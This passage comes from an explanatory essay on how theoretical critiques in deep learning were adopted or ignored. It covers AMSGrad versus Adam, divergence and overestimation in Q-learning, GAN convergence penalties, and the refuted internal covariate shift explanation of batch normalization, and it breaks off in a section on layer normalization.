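PyTorch and Keras, two of the main deep learning libraries, offer AMSGrad as an option in their Adam optimizers. It is off by default, but turning it on takes only one extra argument, so the repair is about as easy to adopt as random search.

Few people seem to have adopted AMSGrad, the variant of Adam proposed with the proof. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2021) counted how often titles and abstracts on arXiv, a preprint server, mentioned each optimizer.

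| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMSGrad | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Adam | 47 | 83 | 119 |
| AMSGrad mentions per 100 for Adam | 15 | 11 | 9 |

Mentions of AMSGrad rose, but more slowly than mentions of Adam. Counting mentions in abstracts is a crude measure of use, because most people who train with Adam don't mention it there, and a paper that mentions AMSGrad may only be analyzing it. The counts also include some false matches, such as seven mentions of "Adam" from before 2014 that predate the optimizer. In 2026, Heilman and Mohanty still had the impression that people use Adam more widely than AMSGrad.

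Researchers responded to the proof more than practitioners did. AdaBound and Yogi, two further variants of Adam, were designed partly to fix the convergence problem. The ICLR conference gave Reddi and colleagues a best-paper award in 2018 and gave the Adam paper its Test of Time award in 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that the Adam paper had over 230,000 citations by the end of that year.

The people who trained well-known language models worried little about the theorem, as their published training settings show. Heilman and Mohanty quote four examples.

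| Model | Optimizer | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | $\sqrt{\beta_2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Adam | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
| GPT-3 | Adam | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| Llama 2 | AdamW | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | AdamW | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.975 |

In all four models, $\beta_1$ is below $\sqrt{\beta_2}$, so the 2018 theorem applies to their settings (for the two AdamW models, to the Adam part of the update). The teams behind the three later models also lowered $\beta_2$ from the default, although Reddi and colleagues had written that their example shows why a large $\beta_2$ is advisable. A lower value may well work better with the very large batches that such models use, as the experiments on batch size suggest.

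The GPT-3 and Llama 2 teams also clipped gradients, scaling any gradient longer than 1 down to length 1. In the three-step example, clipping would turn the slopes $3, -1, -1$ into $1, -1, -1$, and even plain gradient descent would then go to the wrong end. In the counterexample, the rare large gradient carries information the optimizer needs, but people who clip treat such gradients mainly as a threat to stable training and accept some bias to limit their effect.

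### Whether AMSGrad works better

Reddi and colleagues reported that AMSGrad beat Adam in three experiments: logistic regression and a small network on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They were testing their own method and called the study preliminary.

Schmidt and colleagues, who had no optimizer of their own to promote, compared fifteen optimizers on eight problems. They tuned each by random search and repeated the best setting with ten random seeds. The table shows the results after 75 tuning runs with a constant learning rate. The first three rows are losses, where lower is better, and the others are accuracies in percent.

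| Problem | AMSGrad | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy quadratic function | 87.64 | 86.58 |
| Generating MNIST digits | 27.85 | 27.77 |
| Generating Fashion-MNIST images | 23.11 | 23.06 |
| Classifying Fashion-MNIST | 92.26 | 91.69 |
| Classifying CIFAR-10 | 83.42 | 82.95 |
| Classifying CIFAR-100 | 52.34 | 54.84 |
| Classifying house numbers | 95.58 | 94.84 |
| Predicting characters in *War and Peace* | 61.52 | 61.97 |

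Adam did better on five problems and AMSGrad on three, but many of the differences are no larger than the variation between seeds. With other tuning budgets and learning rate schedules, they split the problems 4 to 4 twice, and Adam led 6 to 2 once. These scores come from test data, whereas the critique is about minimizing the training loss. The training loss results were similar, with Adam lower on four problems, AMSGrad lower on two, and ties on the other two.

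If Adam often drifted away from good solutions on problems like these, AMSGrad should have consistently done better. But the benchmark did not include the transformer networks used in modern language models, and its results do not rule out failures on data with rare but important examples. Reddi and colleagues had given an example of such a case: people had seen Adam-like methods fail when learning with very many possible outputs.

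The critique rates level 2 on the uptake scale, an optional setting. The evidence for attributing the setting to the critique is unusually strong, because the switch has the name Reddi and colleagues gave their algorithm and makes exactly the change they proposed. Leaving it off by default was reasonable given the benchmark. AMSGrad also uses more memory than Adam, because it stores three extra numbers for each parameter instead of two. At four bytes per number, this adds 280 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters.

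## Non-convergence and systematic error in value learning and adversarial networks

Ordinary users of Adam never noticed the failure that Reddi and colleagues proved, but people working in reinforcement learning and image generation often saw training fail without knowing why. Theorists later explained some of these failures with very small examples. Practitioners adopted the fixes for two of them and mostly ignored the fixes for a third.

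### Bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data

A reinforcement-learning agent moves through a series of states and receives rewards. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Temporal-difference learning estimates these values from experience. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives reward $r$, the weights $w$ change by

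$$\Delta w = \eta\,\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big]\,\nabla_w V(s),$$

which moves the estimate $V(s)$ toward the target $r + \gamma V(s')$.

The target contains $V(s')$, which is also an estimate, and learning from one's own estimates is called bootstrapping. Most real problems have too many states to store a value for each in a table, so practitioners use function approximation, in which a formula or network with shared weights computes all the values. An update for one state then changes the values of others. Training is off-policy if the data come from a different policy than the one whose values the agent is learning, for example because the agent reuses old experience. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook calls the combination of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy training the deadly triad, because it can make the estimates grow without limit.

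Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, gave the best-known example. In a version with six states, five outer states lead to a central one, which leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so every correct value is zero. The estimates are

$$V_i = w_0 + 2w_i \ \ (i = 1,\dots,5), \qquad V_6 = 2w_0 + w_6 .$$

Setting all the weights to zero gives the right answer, so the formula is flexible enough.

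Suppose training updates all six states equally often. Start with $w_6 = 10$ and the other weights at 1, so the outer values are 3 and the central value is 12. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for every state is 11.88. The central value is slightly too high for this target, so its update lowers $w_0$ a little. But the outer values are far too low, so five updates raise $w_0$, which counts double in the central value. The central value therefore rises, and with it the target for the next pass. If $a$ is the outer value and $c$ the central one, a pass changes them by

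$$\Delta a = \eta\,[\,9(\gamma c - a) - 2(1-\gamma)c\,], \qquad \Delta c = \eta\,[\,10(\gamma c - a) - 5(1-\gamma)c\,].$$

The table shows the result for $\eta = 0.01$.

| Passes through all states | Outer values | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 12 |
| 1 | 3.80 | 12.88 |
| 100 | 122 | 143 |
| 1,000 | about 10,100 | about 10,200 |

Later the estimates swing below zero and back in ever larger waves. With small steps, this happens whenever $\gamma$ is above 14/15.

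Removing any one of the three ingredients prevents the divergence. If the values were stored in a table, the central state's value would shrink toward zero by itself, and the other values would follow. Without bootstrapping, every target would be the actual total reward, which is zero. If the agent generated its own data, it would spend nearly all its time in the central state, where the updates lower $w_0$.

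### Deep Q-networks

Q-learning applies the same idea to actions. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and uses the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Q-learning is off-policy because its target assumes the best next action, whatever the agent actually did. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind reported that a deep Q-network (DQN), which combines Q-learning with a neural network and a memory of old experience, had learned to play many Atari games. It succeeded even though it combined off-policy learning, function approximation and bootstrapping (updating estimates from other estimates), which together can make value estimates diverge.

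One possible reason is its target network, a copy of the main network that computes the targets and stays fixed between occasional updates. But the copy doesn't remove the problem in principle. In a simpler example by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy, one state has the value $w$ and leads to another with the value $2w$, again without rewards. If training updates only the first state, $w$ changes in proportion to $(2\gamma - 1)w$ and grows whenever $\gamma$ is above one half. A target network holding an old weight $w^-$ makes $w$ approach $2\gamma w^-$ instead. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the weight can still nearly double with each new copy, so it grows more slowly but without limit.

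In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) measured how often such failures occur. They trained variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games, three times each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. They called any larger estimate soft divergence.

None of the runs diverged without limit, but 61% of those with plain Q-learning had soft divergence. Estimates often passed a million and then fell back below 100. The rate was 33% for a variant that reduced overestimation, an error explained below, but had no target network, and about 10% for a variant that did both. Plain Q-learning's rate also fell, from 94% to 21%, when it added up ten actual rewards before bootstrapping instead of one. Agents with unrealistic estimates tended to play worse.

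The theory therefore predicted fairly well what makes training less stable, even though the unlimited growth it allowed for never appeared. Van Hasselt and colleagues wrongly expected larger networks to diverge less because they would behave more like tables. With plain Q-learning, larger networks diverged more often than small ones, though they still played better. The runs covered about 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual training length for DQN, so they can't rule out failures late in training.

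Thrun and Schwartz wrote in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993), before Baird's proof, that many researchers had seen value learning fail, sometimes with networks that could have represented a good solution. Value learning also had successes, such as the backgammon program TD-Gammon. Gordon later proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that the weights in TD-Gammon's algorithm may oscillate but cannot diverge.

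The divergence results led most further research to turn for some time to linear approximators, which have better guarantees, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). This was an odd response to Baird's example, which is itself linear. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the guarantee for linear temporal-difference learning depends on on-policy data.

Theorists also offered algorithms that converge on Baird's example. Yao (2023) notes in *Baird Counterexample is Solved* that gradient temporal-difference methods, one family of these algorithms, are still very slow on it. Van Hasselt and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the proposed solutions had mostly not been extended to nonlinear networks or widely adopted. The divergence critique therefore rates level 1. It changed textbooks and, for some years, what researchers studied, but people who train deep networks kept all three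 ingredients and stabilized training in other ways.

### Why the maximum of noisy estimates is too high

Q-learning has a second problem, which doesn't depend on a special arrangement of states. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently wrong by $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is $+1$ in three cases out of four and $-1$ otherwise, so it averages 0.5. With ten actions, the largest estimate averages 0.998.

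Thrun and Schwartz worked out the case of errors spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. If all $m$ actions have the same true value, the expected overestimate is

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}.$$

Bootstrapping passes the error on to earlier states. If the maximum is too high by $b$ in every state, the estimates end up too high by $\gamma b/(1-\gamma)$, or $99b$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. In practice some states and actions are overestimated more than others, which changes how the agent ranks actions. A uniform error would be harmless because the agent would still rank them correctly.

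Thrun and Schwartz studied the problem because their own experiments, from robot learning to chess, had run into difficulties. They calculated, under pessimistic assumptions, that an agent with five actions and a 60-step path to a reward of 1 needs errors below 0.0094. They suggested three remedies, none of which was a small change to Q-learning itself: mixing in more actual rewards, using approximators whose memory grows with the data, and replacing the discount with a fixed penalty per step.

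In 2010, van Hasselt proposed a more direct fix in *Double Q-learning*, which keeps two sets of estimates. One is used to choose the action that looks best, and the other to estimate that action's value. In the two-action example, the second set's error is independent of the choice, so the average is 0, the correct value.

But the double estimate can be too low. If the true values are 1 and 0, with the same errors of $+1$ or $-1$, the ordinary maximum averages 1.25, which is 0.25 too high. The double estimator picks the worse action a quarter of the time, when the better action's estimate is 0 and the other's is 1, so it averages 0.75, which is 0.25 too low.

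### From diagnosis to default

Double Q-learning's first version used tables, and even in 2015 nobody knew whether overestimation was common or harmful in practice. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, found it in DQN on all 49 Atari games they tested. Their repair, Double DQN, lets the main network choose the action and the existing target network evaluate it:

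$$r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{target}}\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_{\text{main}}(s',a')\big).$$

Double DQN needs no additional network. With settings tuned for the original DQN, it raised the median score across games from 93.5% to 114.7% and the mean from 241% to 330%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. Road Runner rose from 233% to 617%, but Centipede fell from 63% to 21%.

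In two games, DQN's scores dropped just as its value estimates rose sharply. Van Hasselt and colleagues attributed this instability to overestimation rather than the kind of divergence in Baird's example, because Double DQN was much more stable on the same games.

In 2018, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger called Double DQN the "ubiquitous solution" for problems with a fixed list of actions in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, people often train one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to evaluate them. This method doesn't explicitly take a maximum over actions, but training still pushes the actor toward actions that the critic overrates. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions, this also causes overestimation. They found that Double DQN's fix hardly helped,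 because the actor changes so slowly that the main and target networks give nearly the same estimates.

Their algorithm, TD3, instead trains two critics and uses the lower estimate:

$$r + \gamma \min\{Q_1(s',a'),\,Q_2(s',a')\}.$$

This change may underestimate values, but the actor tends to avoid undervalued actions, so those errors spread less. The table gives average returns on four simulated walking and running tasks, with and without the change.

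| Task | Full TD3 | TD3 with a single critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |

*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced another widely used algorithm (SAC), also took the minimum of two critics' estimates. It gave the bias as its reason, citing van Hasselt's 2010 paper and TD3, and reported much faster training with two critics, especially on harder tasks. Researchers still build on this design. For example, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, uses TD3 as its starting point.

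For methods that learn action values, this critique rates level 3, a changed default, with strong attribution. Policy-gradient methods are a separate case. Users had run into the failure before Thrun and Schwartz explained it, but widespread adoption took more than two decades and came only after someone had measured the bias at scale and found a fix that added almost no overhead. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) point out that this fix, Double DQN, still leaves some overestimation, because its target network is an old copy of its main network and the errors of the two are correlated. Training two sets of estimates, as in the 2010 algorithm, beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 games.

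### A generator that circles its target

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced this contest to one parameter on each side. Every real example is the number 0. The generator always outputs the number $\theta$, and the discriminator gives a number $x$ the score $\psi x$, where a higher score means that $x$ looks more fake. The generator tries to lower, and the discriminator to raise,

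$$L(\theta,\psi) = f(\psi\theta) + f(0), \qquad f(t) = -\ln(1+e^{-t}).$$

The solution is $\theta = \psi = 0$. With infinitely small gradient steps, the parameters move at the rates

$$\dot\theta = -\psi f'(\psi\theta), \qquad \dot\psi = \theta f'(\psi\theta),$$

so that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\theta^2+\psi^2\big) = -2\theta\psi f'(\psi\theta) + 2\psi\theta f'(\psi\theta) = 0 .$$

The two parameters circle the solution forever at a constant distance. When the generator's parameter reaches 0, the discriminator's slope is at its steepest and pushes it past 0. Real training takes finite steps, and if both networks update at once, the parameters move away from the solution. Near the solution, each step multiplies the squared distance by $1 + \eta^2/4$, so with a step size of $\eta = 0.1$ the distance doubles about every 555 steps.

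To stop the circling, Mescheder and colleagues penalized the discriminator for having a slope at the real examples:

$$R_1 = \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real } x}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big],$$

where $D$ is the discriminator and $\kappa$ the strength of the penalty. In the one-parameter example this equals $\kappa\psi^2/2$. It adds $-\kappa\psi$ to the discriminator's rate of change, and now

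$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\theta^2+\psi^2\big) = -2\kappa\psi^2 .$$

The distance shrinks whenever $\psi$ is not zero, and $\psi$ cannot stay at zero unless $\theta$ is also zero, so the parameters spiral inward. At $\kappa = 1$ the rotation near the solution disappears, and with $\eta = 0.1$ the distance eventually shrinks by about 5% per step.

For larger networks, they proved convergence only when training starts close enough to a solution and the generator can reproduce the real data exactly. The circling also depends on the real data being concentrated on a thin set, like the single point here. An earlier proof had shown that ordinary GAN training converges locally when the data spread out in every direction. Photographs probably resemble the thin case, because most random arrangements of pixels look nothing like a photograph.

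### The penalty in use

GAN users already knew that training was unstable, as Mescheder and colleagues mention in their 2018 paper. The basic remedy also existed, since Roth and colleagues had derived a gradient penalty in 2017 from the idea of adding noise to the images. The 2018 analysis explained why penalties of this type work and produced a simpler one, $R_1$. Without regularization, GANs trained on ImageNet and on large portraits soon produced little variety, but with $R_1$ training was stable.

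The StyleGAN series, the best-known GANs for realistic faces, adopted $R_1$, as Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) note in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*. They also report that removing the penalty from a stripped-down StyleGAN2 often makes training fail. Their own model, R3GAN, keeps $R_1$ and adds $R_2$, the same penalty on generated images. On a test set with 1,000 kinds of image, training with $R_1$ alone quickly diverged at every strength from 0.1 to 100, but training with both penalties was stable. The 2018 theorem applies only when training starts close to a solution, which it rarely does, so these results don't contradict it.

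R3GAN scored 2.75 and StyleGAN2 scored 3.78 on a standard measure of distance from real face photographs, where lower is better. Most of the improvement came from the network design. In shorter runs that changed one thing at a time, the new loss lowered the distance from 12.46 to 11.65, and a modernized architecture then lowered it to 7.05. But Huang and colleagues say the stable loss allowed them to drop StyleGAN's many tricks and modernize the architecture.

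The GAN counterexample rates level 3, with fairly strong attribution because StyleGAN used the specific penalty that came with the analysis. The rating covers only one influential family of GANs, since other designs used other penalties. GANs also kept their reputation for being hard to train despite the proof, and Huang and colleagues think this reputation has done lasting damage to GAN research.

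### The Wasserstein GAN

The Wasserstein GAN, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2017, also had a theoretical motivation. If the discriminator is perfect, training an ordinary GAN minimizes a measure of the difference between real and generated data called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. In the one-parameter example, this divergence is the same for every nonzero $\theta$, so it gives the generator no direction in which to move. The Wasserstein distance, the average distance one has to move the generated data to match the real data, is $|\theta|$ and points the right way. For real networks, one can compute it as

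$$W = \max_{D}\ \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[D(x)]\big),$$

where the maximum is over all functions whose slope never exceeds 1. A popular version, WGAN-GP, trains a neural network for $D$ and penalizes slopes that differ from 1.

*Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues, 2021) argued that the Wasserstein GAN loss doesn't meaningfully approximate the Wasserstein distance in practice, and that this is an advantage. A method that estimates the distance between batches more accurately produces worse images.

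A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose real data are −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and we compare one generated number with one real number at a time. A perfect generator, which draws from the same three values, is off by 0.89 on average, while one that always outputs 0 is off by only 0.67. Stanczuk and colleagues found the same effect with images, where the distance between batches is smaller for blurry averages than for actual photographs. Larger batches would help, but they would have to be impossibly large.

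Some researchers credit WGAN-GP's success to its limit on the discriminator's slope, which can stabilize GANs whatever their loss, and to well-chosen hyperparameters. An earlier large comparison by Lucic and colleagues supports the second explanation, since ordinary GANs did about as well when tuned carefully. Wasserstein theory still deserves some credit because it motivated the limit on the slope.

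Mescheder and colleagues had already proved that the Wasserstein GAN generally fails to converge in their one-parameter example if the discriminator takes a fixed number of steps per generator step. They found the same for WGAN-GP, which they acknowledged worked well in practice. So although the example led to a useful penalty, it would have been a poor guide to which existing methods to avoid.

The images were good, so users had seen no failure to make them doubt the Wasserstein explanation. The critique rates level 1. Some researchers changed how they explained the method, but Stanczuk and colleagues could still list many publications that relied on the Wasserstein explanation, including one of their own.

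## A refuted explanation: batch normalization

As with the Wasserstein GAN, people kept using batch normalization after the usual explanation of why it works was refuted, and this case is better documented. Nearly all image classifiers in use contain it. The title of the paper that introduced it gives its inventors' explanation for its success, which experiments contradicted three years later.

### What batch normalization computes

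A unit in a neural network computes a number, its activation, for every example in the batch. Call these numbers $x_1,\dots,x_m$. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation:

$$\mu = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m (x_i-\mu)^2, \qquad \hat x_i = \frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}, \qquad z_i = \gamma\hat x_i + \beta .$$

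The network passes on $z_i$ instead of $x_i$. It learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ along with its other parameters, so it can undo the normalization where that lowers the loss. The constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, as it does in Adam.

If the activations in a batch are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the normalized values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the example with the value 8 were in a batch with 10, 12 and 14, its normalized value would be −1.34. During training, the output for one image therefore depends on the other images in its batch. After training, the network may process only one image at a time, so it replaces the batch mean and variance with fixed averages from training.

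The gradient calculation has to include the normalization, so batch normalization computes gradients through the mean and variance. Suppose a layer adds a learned constant $b$ to every activation and the next operation subtracts the mean. Raising $b$ raises the mean by the same amount, so the loss stays the same. An optimizer that treats the mean as fixed can keep raising $b$ indefinitely without reducing the loss. Ioffe and Szegedy saw models blow up in early experiments that computed the normalization outside the gradient step.

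### Internal covariate shift

In statistics, covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs. Ioffe and Szegedy applied this idea to the layers inside a network. Each layer's inputs come from the layers before it, which change with every training step, so the distribution of those inputs keeps changing too. They called this internal covariate shift and argued that it slows training because later layers must keep adapting.

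The shift could also push activations into ranges where learning stalls. The sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, for example, has a slope of 0.25 at $x=0$ but only 0.007 at $x=5$, where almost no gradient passes through. Batch normalization was supposed to prevent both problems by holding the mean and variance steady.

With batch normalization, a leading ImageNet classifier matched its earlier accuracy in 7% of the training steps. A combination of several normalized networks set a new record, with the right label missing from its top five predictions for 4.8% of test images. The size of the speedup does not show what caused it.

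Refuting the explanation would matter mainly to people who had used it to design new methods. *Normalization Propagation* (2016), for instance, proposed a way to reduce internal covariate shift without batch statistics. If the shift is harmless, the method solves the wrong problem, although it may still help for another reason.

Batch normalization also drew complaints about the method itself, which hold whichever explanation is right. Irpan (2017) pointed out that almost no other training trick makes the output for one example depend on the rest of the batch, or makes the network compute something different in training and in use. Code that assumes otherwise can break. According to IEEE's reference page *Batch normalization*, a mismatch between training and evaluation statistics often lowers accuracy without any visible error.

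### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht received the Test of Time award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) describes internal covariate shift as a focal point of the argument.

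In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) clarified that he and Rahimi wanted more effort to explain why methods work, but no slowdown in inventing them. By rigor they mainly meant better experiments, controlled like those physicists run, and only secondarily more mathematical theory. Rahimi had also meant to say of batch normalization, "But it works amazingly well in practice," but he panicked on stage and left the sentence out.

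The addendum also corrected one of the speech's examples of unstable training. A change in rounding had turned Adam's $\beta_2$ from 0.999 into 1, which caused divisions by zero. This was a software bug, unrelated to gaps in the theory of Adam.

Yann LeCun of Facebook called the alchemy comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that useful devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also blamed the field's abandonment of neural networks for over ten years on the demand for theoretical guarantees, though that was only one of several reasons. He compared sticking to methods one can analyze to looking for car keys under the street light after losing them somewhere else.

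The Windows on Theory blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* replied that simple cases are a good place to start if the aim is understanding, and that researchers can extend what they learn there to harder cases.

The two sides disagreed less than their language suggests. LeCun also wanted better understanding, and Recht did not ask anyone to stop using methods that lacked a theory. Batch normalization supports LeCun's point that a method can be worth using before anyone understands it. It also supports Rahimi and Recht's complaint, because for three years people repeated an explanation that fairly simple experiments could have tested.

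### Testing the explanation

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues ran such experiments in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They cited the alchemy speech and thanked Rahimi and Recht for comments on a draft, so the dispute may have encouraged the work. They trained a VGG network, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 15,000 steps, with and without batch normalization. Test accuracy was 83% with normalization and 80% without, but the distributions of layer inputs were only marginally more stable with it.

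They then deliberately made the distributions unstable by adding random noise to every activation after each normalization layer and changing the noise's mean and variance at every training step. The layer inputs now shifted more than in a network without normalization. If this shift were what slows training, the network should have trained badly, but it did nearly as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization and much better than the one with none.

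The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all. A defender of the old explanation could argue, perhaps with some truth, that unstable inputs are harmful and that each normalization layer repairs the damage from the noise before it. But Ioffe and Szegedy's claim was about the inputs each layer learns from, and the noisy normalized network trained well even though those inputs were unstable.

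The mean and variance may be the wrong things to measure, so Santurkar and colleagues also tried a definition based on gradients. It measures how much a layer's gradient changes when the earlier layers take their step. For example, in a network with two weights and the loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$, the gradient for $w_2$ at $w_1=1$ and $w_2=2$ is $(w_1w_2-1)\,w_1 = 1$. A step with learning rate 0.1 lowers $w_1$ to 0.8, which reduces the gradient for $w_2$ to 0.48. The shift for $w_2$ is the difference, 0.52.

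By this measure, networks with batch normalization often had more internal covariate shift. The difference was clearest in a 25-layer network without nonlinearities. The unnormalized version had almost no shift throughout training, while in the normalized version the gradients before and after the step were almost uncorrelated. The normalized network still trained far better. This definition of shift is Santurkar and colleagues' own. Someone could propose another definition under which batch normalization does reduce shift, but they would also have to show that this kind of shift affects training.

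### The smoothness account

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization smooths the loss surface. At various points in training, they moved different distances along the gradient and recorded how the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the gradient changed by almost two orders of magnitude less with normalization than without it. When the gradient stays accurate over a longer distance, the optimizer can take larger steps.

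They also proved a result about single layers. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $z_i$, the value that the normalization passes on for example $i$. The squared length of the gradient with respect to the layer's original outputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ is then at most

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\sum_i g_i^2 - \frac1m\Big(\sum_i g_i\Big)^2 - \frac1m\Big(\sum_i g_i\hat x_i\Big)^2\right).$$

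The two subtracted terms follow from the normalization. Adding the same amount to all the $x_i$, or stretching them all away from their mean, leaves the normalized values unchanged. The loss can't change in those two directions, so the gradient has no component along them. The constant $b$ was useless in the earlier example for the same reason.

If $\sigma$ is smaller than $\gamma$, the factor in front makes the gradient longer, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a smoother surface. Santurkar and colleagues answer that $\sigma$ tends to be large in practice, but this is an observation about their networks and isn't part of the proof.

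Dividing by other measures of size, such as the average absolute value, also produced smoothing and worked about as well as batch normalization. These variants produced larger shifts in the input distributions than no normalization, which is further evidence against the original explanation.

### Learning rates and directions

Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, found that batch normalization helps mainly by allowing higher learning rates. They trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. With normalization, it trained in 165 passes through the data at an initial learning rate of 0.1. Without normalization, they had to lower the rate to 0.0001, and training took about 2,400 passes and ended with lower accuracy. When they trained the normalized network at 0.0001 too, it did no better than the unnormalized one.

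This is hard to explain by internal covariate shift, because steadier layer inputs should also help at a low learning rate. It fits the smoothness account, in which normalization helps by allowing larger steps.

Bjorck and colleagues also looked at why the unnormalized network couldn't take large steps. Activations grew from layer to layer, and a single large update could make them explode in the deepest layers. Normalizing only the final layer allowed a learning rate of 0.03 and gave about two thirds of the improvement in accuracy. Updating the mean and variance only every other batch did not allow high learning rates, which suggests that the correction has to follow every step. Bjorck and colleagues also attributed the better accuracy on new images to the larger steps, which add noise to training that may steer it toward solutions that generalize better.

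A third account starts from the fact that doubling all of a unit's incoming weights doubles both its activations and their standard deviation, so the normalized values stay the same. The weights $w$ then determine only a direction, and the learned scale $\gamma$ alone sets the length. For inputs with mean zero and covariance matrix $S$, the effective weights are

$$\tilde w = \gamma\,\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^\top S w}} .$$

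Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018), in *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, proved that this separation of length and direction can speed up training. For a single unit with normally distributed data, all the points where the gradient is zero lie on one line, whatever the loss function. Gradient descent can find the direction of that line first and search for the length separately. With suitable step sizes, the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor per step, whereas ordinary gradient descent on this problem slows down as it goes. Photographs are not normally distributed, so the proof doesn't cover the networks people use batch normalization in. The account gets some support from weight normalization, which separates length and direction without batch statistics and speeds up training in similar ways.

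Kohler and colleagues doubted the smoothness account. They objected that smoothing can speed up gradient descent only by a constant factor, that the analysis covers just one direction at each point, and that it holds $\gamma$ and $\beta$ fixed although networks learn them. The last two objections limit what the theorems establish. The first is weaker, because a constant factor could account for the 14-fold speedup that Ioffe and Szegedy reported.

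### What happened to the old explanation

Some teachers dropped internal covariate shift as an explanation. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues write that it seems not to be valid, and they call the smoothness account an intuition too. They consider internal covariate shift no worse than thousands of other vague claims in the field's papers, and think critics singled it out because it was so well known. Lipton is not neutral, since he co-wrote *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, which criticized the same explanation in 2018. Kainz tells students plainly in *Deep Learning*, a set of lecture notes from Imperial College London, that the original motivation was wrong. He credits Lipton for this, but his slide links to the paper by Kohler and colleagues.

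Others kept the internal covariate shift explanation. Fleuret's course handout *Deep learning* (2020) introduces batch normalization by quoting Ioffe and Szegedy's account. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites Santurkar and colleagues on smoothness but still suggests that keeping a function's outputs centered on zero could reduce "internal covariate shifts".

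In July 2025, Ioffe and Szegedy received a Test of Time award of their own, from the ICML conference. SlidesLive's *Batch Normalization* (2025) lists the award talk with the subtitle "the right, the wrong, and the unexpected". kyscg's *BatchNorm ten years on*, a viewer's blog post, reports that Ioffe spent part of the talk on later research for and against the proposed explanations. Conference Intel's *Batch Normalization*, an AI-written review, adds that he was honest about what the paper had gotten wrong and adopted the smoothness account. The review is weak evidence for his exact position, but it agrees with the subtitle.

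The blog post also reports Ioffe's figures for training Google's Inception network. Batch normalization cut the training time from 30 days to 15, and the higher learning rates it allowed cut the time further to three days. If the figures are right, more of the speedup came from the higher learning rates than from normalization at the old rate, much as Bjorck and colleagues found.

### Why language models use layer normalization

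Most language models don't use batch normalization, but the refuted explanation isn't the reason. Jimmy Ba, one of Adam's inventors, and two colleagues introduced the usual alternative, layer normalization, in 2016, before both the alchemy speech and the experiments. It uses the same formula but takes the mean and variance over the $n$ activations of one example instead of over the batch:

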